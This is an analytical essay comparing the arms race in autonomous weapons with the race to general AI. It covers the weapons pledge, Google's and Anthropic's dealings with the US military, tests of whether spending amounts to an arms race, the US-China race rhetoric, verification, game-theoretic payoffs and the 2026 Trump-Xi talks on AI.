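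The organisers of the pledge had a better answer, that refusal can make a kind of work shameful. Walsh had tested this in the spring of 2018, after KAIST, a South Korean university, opened a military AI laboratory with an arms manufacturer. More than 50 researchers abroad said they would stop collaborating with KAIST. Walsh argued that the university's actions would "only accelerate this arms race", as the Future of Life Institute (2018) reported. Within days KAIST's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers ended the boycott. Stigma is likely to work on a university because it needs foreign colleagues. A state weapons laboratory can do without them, so stigma is likely to slow it only if skilled people are scarce.

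Brin's argument resembles Sam Altman's case for founding OpenAI, which was that somebody other than Google should build general AI first. Hassabis and Musk rejected this reasoning for autonomous weapons but acted on something like it in the race to general AI. Their positions may have been consistent, because a careful developer of general AI might avoid a disaster that a careless one would cause, so it could matter a lot who builds it first. Building an assassination drone carefully does not prevent it from killing people after somebody copies it or sells it on.

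### Google in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026

In February 2025, Google removed from its principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. In a blog post, Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, justified the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they said democracies should lead. Hassabis did not break the 2018 pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, but Google dropped the wider promise its employees had won.

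A year later, the US government tried to make another laboratory drop its limits. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, was already using Anthropic's Claude models and demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to compel it under a law meant for wartime production.

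After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, so it is unclear how much the government gained by switching. But a rival in the race to general AI had replaced Anthropic, as one would expect from Brin's argument.

Anthropic's refusal also differed from the 2018 pledge, whose signers agreed that nobody should ever delegate the decision to kill to a machine. Dario Amodei argued that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence and offered to help make the systems more reliable. His objection is closer to the concern about cutting corners in the AGI race than to the case for a ban, and more reliable models would weaken it.

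Brian Tomasik had predicted in 2013 that governments would not leave such an important technology in private hands. The government's threat to compel Anthropic was a step in that direction, though it did not confiscate anything from the company. Tegmark, who had organised the pledge, responded on the day of the deadline that people's rights and safety should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He asked lawmakers to write the limits into law, which would stop American companies from winning a contract by offering to drop them.

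## Scholars who tested the phrase "AI arms race"

By 2018, campaigners were using the phrase "arms race" to argue for a ban on autonomous weapons, and American officials to argue for bigger budgets. Michael Griffin, who wanted more money for AI and was then an under secretary of defence, said there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it". Neither group had much reason to check whether the phrase was accurate. A few scholars did check, and most thought it was inaccurate.

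### Talk of a race and the race itself

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, distinguished the risks of an actual race to develop AI from the risks of the story that there is one. They dated the five-page paper 15 November 2017, the third day of the first formal UN meeting on autonomous weapons.

The distinction between the story of a race and the race itself is useful because either can exist without the other. A government that believes a rival is far ahead may skip tests to catch up, even if the rival is doing nothing unusual. Two companies can race in secret while their spokespeople talk about cooperation. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that both the story and the race could lead to conflict and to corner-cutting on safety and governance. But the two need different remedies, because accurate information about the rival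 would correct a false belief but would not stop a real race.

The two scholars did less to distinguish weapons from general AI. They observed that people used the language of a race "sometimes in a military context, but also more broadly". As evidence that strategies were really changing, they cited companies competing for a limited pool of talented researchers and states such as China announcing that they wanted to lead the world in AI. Neither is a weapons programme, and a country can aim to lead in AI without trying to build general AI. Their term, a race for "strategic advantage", could cover competition over weapons, general AI or leadership in AI. Such a broad term suits a study of equally broad rhetoric, but each competition needs its own evidence.

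To encourage collaboration, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop powerful AI, and asked what researchers could do to help. A better description would be useful, but it would do little to reassure a military whose rival is buying thousands of drones.

### "AI is not a weapon"

The security scholars began with a simpler objection, that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz concluded from this that racing makes sense only if being first brings a lasting advantage, which it may not with AI. If companies make most of the advances and armies can adapt them easily, military AI will spread quickly and the first army to use it will not stay ahead for long. The leaders could stay ahead for longer if the important military uses come from secret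 defence research or need computing power that only the richest can afford.

Being first may also matter less than knowing what to do with an invention. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw it as a base for planes that spotted targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a floating airfield and transformed naval warfare.

Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military's plans for AI, made a similar case in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, published in Defense One in April 2018. She described AI as a catch-all name for many techniques and listed military uses that involve no shooting, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. She thought "arms race" was too simple a term for a technology that might destabilise countries more by taking people's jobs than by arming their soldiers. She also thought the term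 hid how much researchers and companies in the United States and China worked together.

Kania thought that calling the competition an "arms race" wrongly suggested arms control as the remedy. Arms control works best on things that inspectors can count, and she doubted that a ban could contain techniques that researchers published openly and anyone could buy. She preferred that rivals share safety measures, as the United States had done when it openly shared the technology behind locks it developed during the Cold War to prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. She did not deny that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were competing.

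Heather Roff received a grant in 2015 to study human control of weapons. In April 2019 she wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the arms race frame "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Paul Scharre quotes the line in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and adds that AI is not like a missile or a tank.

This objection works against the phrase "AI arms race" but not against everything people meant by it. An armed quadcopter is a weapon, and countries can have an arms race in quadcopters just as they can in battleships. The objection therefore applies to the phrase "global AI arms race" in the 2015 letter, but not to the Asilomar principle against an arms race "in lethal autonomous weapons".

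Even scholars who disliked the phrase "AI arms race" still used the word "race". In September 2018, Horowitz wrote in Foreign Policy that Beijing and Washington were "the current leaders in this race", meaning the contest between nations over AI as a whole.

### Wallace's test

Scharre tested the phrase more exactly. He began with the 2015 letter's warning of a global arms race and asked whether the competition of 2021 met Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Wallace required that military spending grow abnormally fast because of the rivalry itself, that the rivals' foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other, and that their capabilities be roughly comparable.

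Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10 percent and as high as 20 to 25 percent. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the last two conditions, but he thought military AI clearly did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that American military research and development on AI came to $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget.

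That figure is a share of the budget, but Wallace asked about growth. Doubling spending on AI research in 2021 would have raised the Pentagon's total budget by only 0.7 percent, so military AI could not have passed the test however fast it was growing. Yet one of Scharre's own examples of an arms race, between Britain and Germany before 1914, was mainly naval, and it would be odd to say it was not a race because the armies were growing more slowly.

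Growth in AI spending alone looks more like a race. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is about 31 percent a year, but almost any new technology grows that fast from a small base. So Scharre's verdict was right for 2021, mainly because the sums were so small.

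### Military spending in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $75 billion for drones and defences against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Of this, $54.6 billion would go to a recently created office for autonomous warfare, about 240 times the $225.9 million it received the year before. The office would have more money than the whole defence budget of Ukraine, South Korea or Israel, according to *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets*.

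| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5 billion | American military research and development on AI, by an outside estimate |
| 2021 | About $0.8 billion | The Pentagon's own request for AI |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | The Pentagon's own request for AI |
| 2026 | $0.2 billion | The autonomous warfare office |
| 2027 | $54.6 billion, requested | The autonomous warfare office, including drone production, training and logistics |

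These figures are hard to compare. The first two are only a year apart but differ sixfold, largely because they count different things. The 2027 request pays for making drones, training people to operate them and keeping them supplied, so much of it is not for AI, and some of the drones will have human pilots. Still, the request for the office is about 3.6 percent of the proposed defence budget, five times the share that Scharre found too small for an arms race.

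The Pentagon's total request of $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than in 2026, would also easily pass Wallace's threshold. But DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $350 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Without that money, the budget would grow by about 9 percent before adjusting for inflation, just under Wallace's threshold. Most of the money for the autonomous warfare office depends on the same procedure, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Even if Congress approved everything, AI would not be the main reason for the budget's growth, because the office would account for only about an eighth of the increase.

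An arms race also needs a second country, but China does not publish how much it spends on military AI. Its government announced increases of 7.2 percent in the whole defence budget for each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below his rate for an arms race. Alexandr Wang told a US House committee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, but he was not a neutral source, because he was then head of Scale AI, which was selling AI to the Pentagon.

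It is also unclear whether rivalry with China explains the American request. Jay Hurst, the official who presented it, said that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", which is a reason to buy drones whoever the enemy is. Scharre has continued to reject the idea of a spending race. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI made up about 1 percent of the American defence budget, and that militaries were really competing over which could adopt it best.

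The old evidence against an arms race in autonomous weapons no longer holds, but nobody has shown that there is one. The United States has proposed the sort of increase that an arms race would involve. Showing that there is a race would also require evidence that China is doing the same and that each country is responding to the other.

### Why a security dilemma is dangerous enough

Scharre's article is less reassuring than its title. He argued that militaries faced a security dilemma over AI that could leave all of them worse off.

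Scharre saw speed as one danger, as Robert Work had. He compared the pressure to keep up with a faster rival to what biologists call an arms race, in which predators and prey grow steadily faster and neither gets ahead. He was willing to speak of an "arms race in speed" in this looser sense. Such a race might leave forces fighting faster than political leaders could give orders, which would make a war harder to limit or end. Stock markets have had similar trouble with high-speed trading programs, whose interactions have made prices plunge. Regulators responded by requiring exchanges to halt trading automatically when prices move too quickly, but wars have no regulator who could impose a similar halt.

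The other danger is that militaries will field AI before they have tested it properly. In a summary of his 2019 essay for CNAS, Scharre wrote that the real danger for each country was that "the perception of a race" would make everyone rush, rather than that it would fall behind. A study ordered by Congress found in 2019 that the Pentagon's testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe. Militaries also tolerate accidents more readily than most organisations. From 2006 to 2020, accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all those who died.

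Scharre's evidence that competition causes such shortcuts is weaker. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, whose developers skipped most of the planned tests for one hazard. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, which "was more important than making sure we'd done all the testing we could", and no foreign rival was close to fielding a better aircraft of this kind. The case shows that militaries cut testing under pressure, and it is reasonable to expect fear of China to add to that pressure. Scharre's better examples come from business, where he thought the rush to beat competitors may have contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airline autopilots.

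In both Scharre's argument and the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, competitors take risks because they fear losing to somebody less careful. Scharre, however, was writing about armies and did not expect a robot uprising.

The two races differ in whom a mistake harms first. An unreliable weapon endangers an army's own soldiers first, so commanders have a strong reason to test it. They can also learn from an early accident and fix the next version. In the race to general AI, one failure could harm everyone and leave nobody able to correct it. The weapons race comes close to this only if an accident starts a war, which is why Scharre worried most about escalation.

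### Is the race to general AI an arms race?

Horowitz dealt only with narrow AI, and Scharre's test was about military budgets. Neither judged whether "arms race" suited a competition to build general AI. Security scholars have studied that competition more recently. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House prepared with the research organisation RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argued that the danger comes mostly from the long, uncertain period before general AI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. She therefore thought that reaching it faster could make the world more stable. The 2013 model, which covers how much care each team takes, implies the opposite.

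By Wallace's test, the AGI race is not an arms race, because Wallace counted military budgets and companies do most of the spending on AGI. Katja Grace objects on different grounds in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She accepts that people are going fast and call it racing, but denies that going fast is clearly good for them, "even selfishly". In an ordinary arms race, a country that builds more missiles than its neighbour gets what it wanted, at least for a while, but a company that builds a superintelligence it cannot control may gain nothing or end up worse off. Grace reported in *Time* that she surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in 2022, and that nearly half thought high-level machine intelligence would have at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

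Whether racing is irrational depends on how bad losing would be. In the 2013 model, a team at full enmity has a selfish reason to gamble. Grace's objection therefore applies best to competitors who could accept second place, probably including most companies.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that politicians took up the phrase without noticing that it commits them to beliefs about superintelligence. Nobody bases American car policy on winning a "car race" with China. Talk of an AI race makes more sense for people who expect superintelligence, because they think whoever builds it first may determine how safe it is and what happens afterwards.

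### Can talk of a race start one?

Scharre advised governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because such claims could encourage other states to take shortcuts. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since developed this worry. In 2026 he and three colleagues, including the editor of the news site Transformer, completed a study of how technology companies had used the idea of an AI race with China. One of the four summarised it in Transformer.

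The idea took hold in the United States after China published its AI plan in 2017, and companies soon began to invoke it. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both won large contracts. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times. Google was milder, telling the government that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records.

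Officials have also used the race to justify opposite policies. Under President Biden, officials who feared that China might build general AI first restricted China's access to advanced chips. President Trump's advisers mostly doubted that general AI was close and defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which was a reason to export chips. Both groups called it "the AI race", so it was easy to miss that the goal had changed from building general AI first to national leadership.

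China's policies do not match the American story well. Its main AI strategy, called AI+, does not mention general AI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a crash programme would need. Some Chinese companies want to build general AI, but with far less money. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

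Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Contributors to a Cambridge collection from the Bennett School (2026) make the same argument about an arms race between the two countries. One of them, Verity Harding, formerly head of policy at DeepMind, called the idea of such a race a prophecy that "fosters nationalism", according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

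For the prophecy to be self-fulfilling, talk of a race has to change what the United States does, and China then has to respond by racing. The evidence for the first step is good, although companies that lobbied for policies may have got them for other reasons. There is little evidence that China responds by racing. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made life harder for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. This is plausible, but Americans had been telling the story for almost nine years by the time of the study, which found no Chinese rush to general AI, so any such effect on China has been slow.

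The phrase may have influenced the United States faster. As Bostrom pointed out about the Allies and the German bomb, a country can cut corners because of a rival that isn't racing. A one-sided rush would not be an arms race by Wallace's definition, which requires the rivals to drive each other's spending. If contractors' lobbying explains the Pentagon's AI budget, that spending also fails Wallace's test, because its cause is domestic.

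### The reply that the rivalry is real

Critics of this work answer that the two countries are competing, whatever the competition is called. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, attributes the competition to the two governments' different aims for how the world should be organised. It accuses China of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, and of using state power to favour its own technology companies. On this view, talk of a race describes a conflict that already existed. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, treats the race as a real contest between the two countries, in which private laboratories increasingly rival states in power.

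The reply is right that a change of vocabulary would not settle the countries' disagreements, and few of the sceptics claim it would. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real, and questions only whether it is a race for general AI that the first to finish wins permanently. Countries can be rivals without being in such a race. The United States and China also compete in shipbuilding and medicine, and nobody thinks that the first to reach some point in either will dominate the other forever. According to the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan, Chinese developers are racing to make AI efficient, widely used and part of physical machines. A country that believes it is in a sprint to general AI might sacrifice safety for a few months' lead, which would help it little in the kind of competition Chan describes.

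The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes of two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. For general AI, there is much better evidence of the race among companies. The existing race to general AI is mainly between companies based in the United States, as a passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) states. Those companies would still be racing each other if China dropped out.

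## What each race required of those who wanted to cooperate

In 2018, people who wanted to slow the race to general AI had to persuade a handful of companies, while those who wanted to stop the weapons race had to persuade governments, some of which were preparing to fight each other. The two races also differed in what the participants would have to give up and in how others could check that they had done so.

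| Question | Weapons race | AGI race |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree? | States, above all the main military powers | The leading developers, and states if they pay for the work or take it over |
| What do they give up? | A class of weapon | Speed, and possibly the chance to be first |
| What can outsiders check? | Factories, sales and stockpiles, but not easily whether software or a person chose a target | Large data centres and, with access, safety tests |
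| Does the leader gain from restraint? | Yes, if others would soon copy its weapons | Yes, if it might lose control of what it builds |
| What does one defector do to the rest? | Gains an advantage in battle, though a treaty can still bind everyone else | May cause a disaster for everyone, or gain a lead that nobody can reverse |

A state that renounces autonomous weapons keeps its aircraft, missiles and remotely piloted drones, but a developer that slows down may give up the entire prize if Bostrom is right that the first to finish could dominate everyone else. The developer can, however, slow down a little at a time. Anthropic could try a six-week delay in November 2026 and then decide what to do next, whereas a state that signs a ban expects it to be permanent.

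The leader's reasons for restraint also differ between the two races. The 2015 letter gives a leading military power one good selfish reason: cheap weapons would spread. A country with costly aircraft carriers has more to lose from swarms of cheap drones than a country without any. But this is a reason for restraint only if the leader thinks its restraint would keep others from building the drones. In the AGI race, a leader that fears losing control of its system has a reason to be careful even if nobody copies the system.

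One defector does less damage to a weapons treaty than to an agreement on general AI. The United States never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, but the countries that did join still destroyed millions of mines. With general AI, the least careful developer might decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Most of those projects probably had no chance of success, because the strongest models now cost enormous sums to train. Only a small number of developers therefore have to agree now, but that number may grow, since better algorithms could eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

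Rivals in the AGI race can also help each other without an agreement. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish what it learns about controlling AI. An army has no such reason to improve its enemy's drones, except perhaps with features that prevent an accidental war. Sharing safety methods is the one kind of cooperation that a government can begin alone, though better methods may tempt developers into riskier releases.

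### Inspecting software

Inspectors need things they can count, as Kania pointed out, but inspections may also reveal too much. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) discusses an explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman of why arms control agreements are so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If no method does both, states may prefer to pay for an arms race.

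Vaynman and another colleague, Tristan Volpe, identified two features of a technology that make the problem worse. One is that its military and civilian versions look alike, so inspectors have to examine it closely. The other is that armies and businesses use it everywhere, so a close inspection will also reveal a lot of other things.

Autonomous weapons seem to do badly on both counts. To tell whether a drone waits for a human order, inspectors would have to read its software, which would also show them how it recognises its targets, and so how to fool it. The army could install different software the next day. Katzke and Futerman consider a treaty on all AI infeasible and suggest that states deal with autonomous military drones in separate agreements, but they do not explain how anyone would inspect the drones.

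A treaty might rely on other evidence, such as records of who ordered each attack, which states could agree to keep and to show investigators after a disputed strike. An army could forge the records, but it would have to do so consistently and hope that nobody involved talked. Sales are easier to monitor than software because manufacturers have to tell customers what their products do. Verification would therefore work better against the open trade that could supply warlords and terrorists than against a major power that kept its weapons secret. The 2015 letter warned of both a black market and a race between great powers, and verification would do more to address the first.

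Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about cooperation on superintelligence. A project to build one would need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on the technology yet, because it doesn't exist. States could keep the computers that train such a system separate from military computers, so that inspectors would not come across military secrets. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could supply further evidence. Verification becomes harder if developers learn to train across many small sites or with far fewer chips.

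A satellite can show that somebody has built a data centre but not what they are training in it. The leading companies train ever-larger models to sell to the public, and armed forces use some of the same models. If superintelligence comes from training a still larger model of this kind, inspectors will have no separate project to find. States would then have to limit all the largest training runs, including commercial ones, which would be a much greater sacrifice than giving up a military project.

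### Checking a rule without revealing who is ahead

Inspection may seem to conflict with the 2013 model, in which a race is safest when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. Under that model, inspectors could do harm by revealing how capable rivals are.

But an inspector can check whether a developer has kept a rule without finding out whether that developer is ahead. If two laboratories agree to run the same safety tests before they release a model, an outside auditor can confirm that both ran them without revealing that one laboratory is two months behind. The audit then gives neither laboratory a new reason to hurry.

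Information does harm in the model only because teams can respond to it by cutting precautions. If an agreement held every team to complete safety, the most capable team would win and its AI would work, whatever the teams knew about each other. The 2013 result therefore applies to races without enforceable rules, and it is not a reason to avoid checking compliance once a rule exists. An inspection would be dangerous if it revealed who was ahead shortly before the agreement collapsed.

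Some rules are harder to check discreetly than others. Checking a rule about precautions or the amount of computing power reveals fairly little about who has the best methods. The limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 apply to capability, so an inspector would have to measure it. The inspector could announce no more than whether each laboratory had stayed under the limit, but a laboratory would still learn something important if it heard that its rival had just reached the limit.

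Complete secrecy about capability would not be safe either. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms pacing each other need to notice when one of them speeds up. Unlike planes or missiles, AI also "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, so two governments could each conclude that they were stronger and go to war. Secrecy might make laboratories more careful but war more likely, and the 2013 model cannot show which effect is larger because it does not include war.

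### What the confusion did to cooperation

Neither remedy works for the other race. If every leading laboratory stopped training new models, armies could still buy drones, and a ban on the drones would not affect a company training a language model.

Confusing the two races did bring some benefits. It is reasonable to infer from the headlines about Musk and Hawking that their earlier warnings about AI brought the weapons campaign coverage and signatures. DeepMind's founders also signed the 2018 pledge. It is harder to find a benefit for people who worried about superintelligence, because the weapons campaign got them no promise from any laboratory to slow down.

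The two races are also worth discussing together because one could affect the other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how autonomous weapons could weaken nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other partly because each could still retaliate after a first strike. Fast autonomous weapons might destroy command centres, or the nuclear weapons themselves, before anyone could respond. Small drones might also do great damage without clearly justifying nuclear retaliation, until the victim felt it had to use force to stop them. A race to build such weapons would raise tensions and leave rivals less willing to cooperate on general AI. If so, a weapons treaty could indirectly help with the AGI race by making governments less afraid of each other.

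The main problem with the phrase "AI arms race" is that it presents general AI as a weapon, something that one country wins and its enemies lose. American officials came to talk this way. The government's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this will regard a safety agreement much like an offer to disarm.

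It is well documented that officials talk like this, but the claim that the confusion of 2015 to 2017 made them do so is a weak inference. The cadets and staff at West Point who talked to David Chalmers had already reached the same conclusion by 2010, five years before the weapons letter. In the best-known recent case for racing, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons because he expects it to give a decisive military advantage. His argument does not depend on confusing superintelligence with drones. Companies that wanted contracts or lighter regulation also had their own reasons to talk about a race with China. The shared phrase probably made the idea easier to repeat, but anyone who believed in a decisive advantage would have found another way to express it.

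A less dramatic harm seems more likely. Politicians can respond to public fear of an "AI arms race" with a promise about only one of the two races, and voters who don't distinguish them may think the politicians have dealt with both.

### The case for racing

If general AI is dangerous to everyone, perhaps nobody should want to win the race to build it. To test that claim, one needs the best argument on the other side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set it out more fully than many of its supporters do. A state should race, on this view, if four things are true:

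1. Somebody can build general AI soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The state's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. Another state is racing or probably will.

Supporters add that general AI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so it would be better to have it sooner. They also argue that slowing down may do little for safety, because researchers need powerful models to study, and those models could help researchers find ways to control later ones.

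Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is the hardest to dismiss. He wrote in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could use part of its lead for extra safety work, as could the developer in Bostrom's example who was two years ahead. The public-information version of the 2013 model also supports his argument up to a point, since in that version a larger lead makes the leader more careful.

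Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a cautious government could decide to go ahead. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. The government would then see going ahead as less risky. The same government would do better to wait if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5 percent.

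In the model, a team gains a healthy lead through skill, without giving up any safety, but a real country that gets ahead by neglecting precautions takes on some of the risk that the lead was supposed to reduce. The leading country must also be willing to stop and use its lead when the time comes. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to stand by while the United States finishes, and then to accept American terms.

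### Should anyone want to win?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that it makes racing more dangerous in three ways:

- **War:** If a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power has a reason to attack the project before it is finished.
- **Loss of control:** The first superintelligence can be decisive only if AI improves so fast that rivals have no time to catch up. Its builders would then have very little time to learn how to control it.
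- **Concentration of power:** The few people in charge of a system that can defeat foreign armies could also take over their own country.

The second argument is the best. It implies that winning is worth most when the winner is least likely to stay in control. Controlling such a system might turn out to be easy, so the winner would not necessarily fail. But a government that assumes an explosive advance when it estimates the value of winning should, to be consistent, also assume one when it estimates the danger.

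The argument about war is less certain. Rendall and colleagues list war among the main dangers of a race but also give reasons for doubt. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over what looks like an ordinary data centre. They reply that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Concentrated power is a serious worry for a democracy, and it troubled OpenAI's founders in 2017, but it would not deter a ruler who wanted that power.

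Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner could dominate its rivals. A slightly better AI may not be enough against a rival that has the previous version, and a large lead would be hard to keep because rivals can steal models. On a five-level scale of computer security, people generally put AI companies at level two or three, and only the highest level would keep out a determined state.

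They also argue that safety research may help less than the supporters hope. Much of that research consists of tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and a developer that would lose too much by stopping has little use for the results. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

Both papers assign numbers to the choice between racing and holding back. The table shows what one state gets in each case, first under the view that favours racing and then under the two views that oppose it. Katzke and Futerman's grid fits their argument only if the column player's number comes first in each cell, so the table's figures assume that order.

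| What happens | The case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs in the case for racing form a prisoner's dilemma, so a state should race whatever its rival does. In Katzke and Futerman's version, a state should race if it expects its rival to race, but if it expects the rival to hold back, it should hold back too, for a payoff of 10 instead of 2. They call this a trust dilemma because each side wants to cooperate and only needs enough confidence that the other will.

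How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on the payoffs. In the paper's example, where mutual restraint is worth 10, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. Inspections could then be far from perfect and still provide enough confidence. But the 10 is only an illustration. If mutual restraint were worth 3, the state would need to be more than 50 percent sure.

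Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum overstate how well their figures support their conclusion. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet a state with these payoffs never does worse by racing. It gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to take the exact numbers seriously, but this result depends only on the order of the outcomes.

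Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race. This is plausible because security dilemmas work this way. In 2025 they saw several signs that states were not racing: governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the strongest models. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

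Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but cannot tell whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would. The threat would also stop working once developers no longer needed large data centres that an enemy could hit.

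The arguments are good reasons not to start a race between states, but weaker reasons to drop out of one that has already begun, which is the situation Aschenbrenner thought the United States was in. They also come from a small group of people, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with one other person. And they are mainly about states, while the race that clearly exists is between companies. The argument about loss of control applies to companies too, since they would suffer from it as much as countries would. But companies do not bomb each other's data centres, and most of them could tolerate coming second, so they have less to fear from racing and less to gain from winning than states do.

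### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to set up the channel at the first meeting, in September. The White House said they had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to China, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

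They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His proposal concerned AI in general, and the account does not mention military decisions. It also reports that Trump called for more cooperation in areas such as farm products, energy and super intelligence. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

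The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Both accounts can be true, since leaders discuss more than one thing at a meeting, but they describe different commitments. A country could involve a human in every military decision and still race to build a superintelligence in a civilian laboratory. It could also keep all its AI under control and use it to run killer drones. Xi's phrase more closely addresses the danger in the AGI race, while Bessent's more closely addresses the danger in the weapons race.

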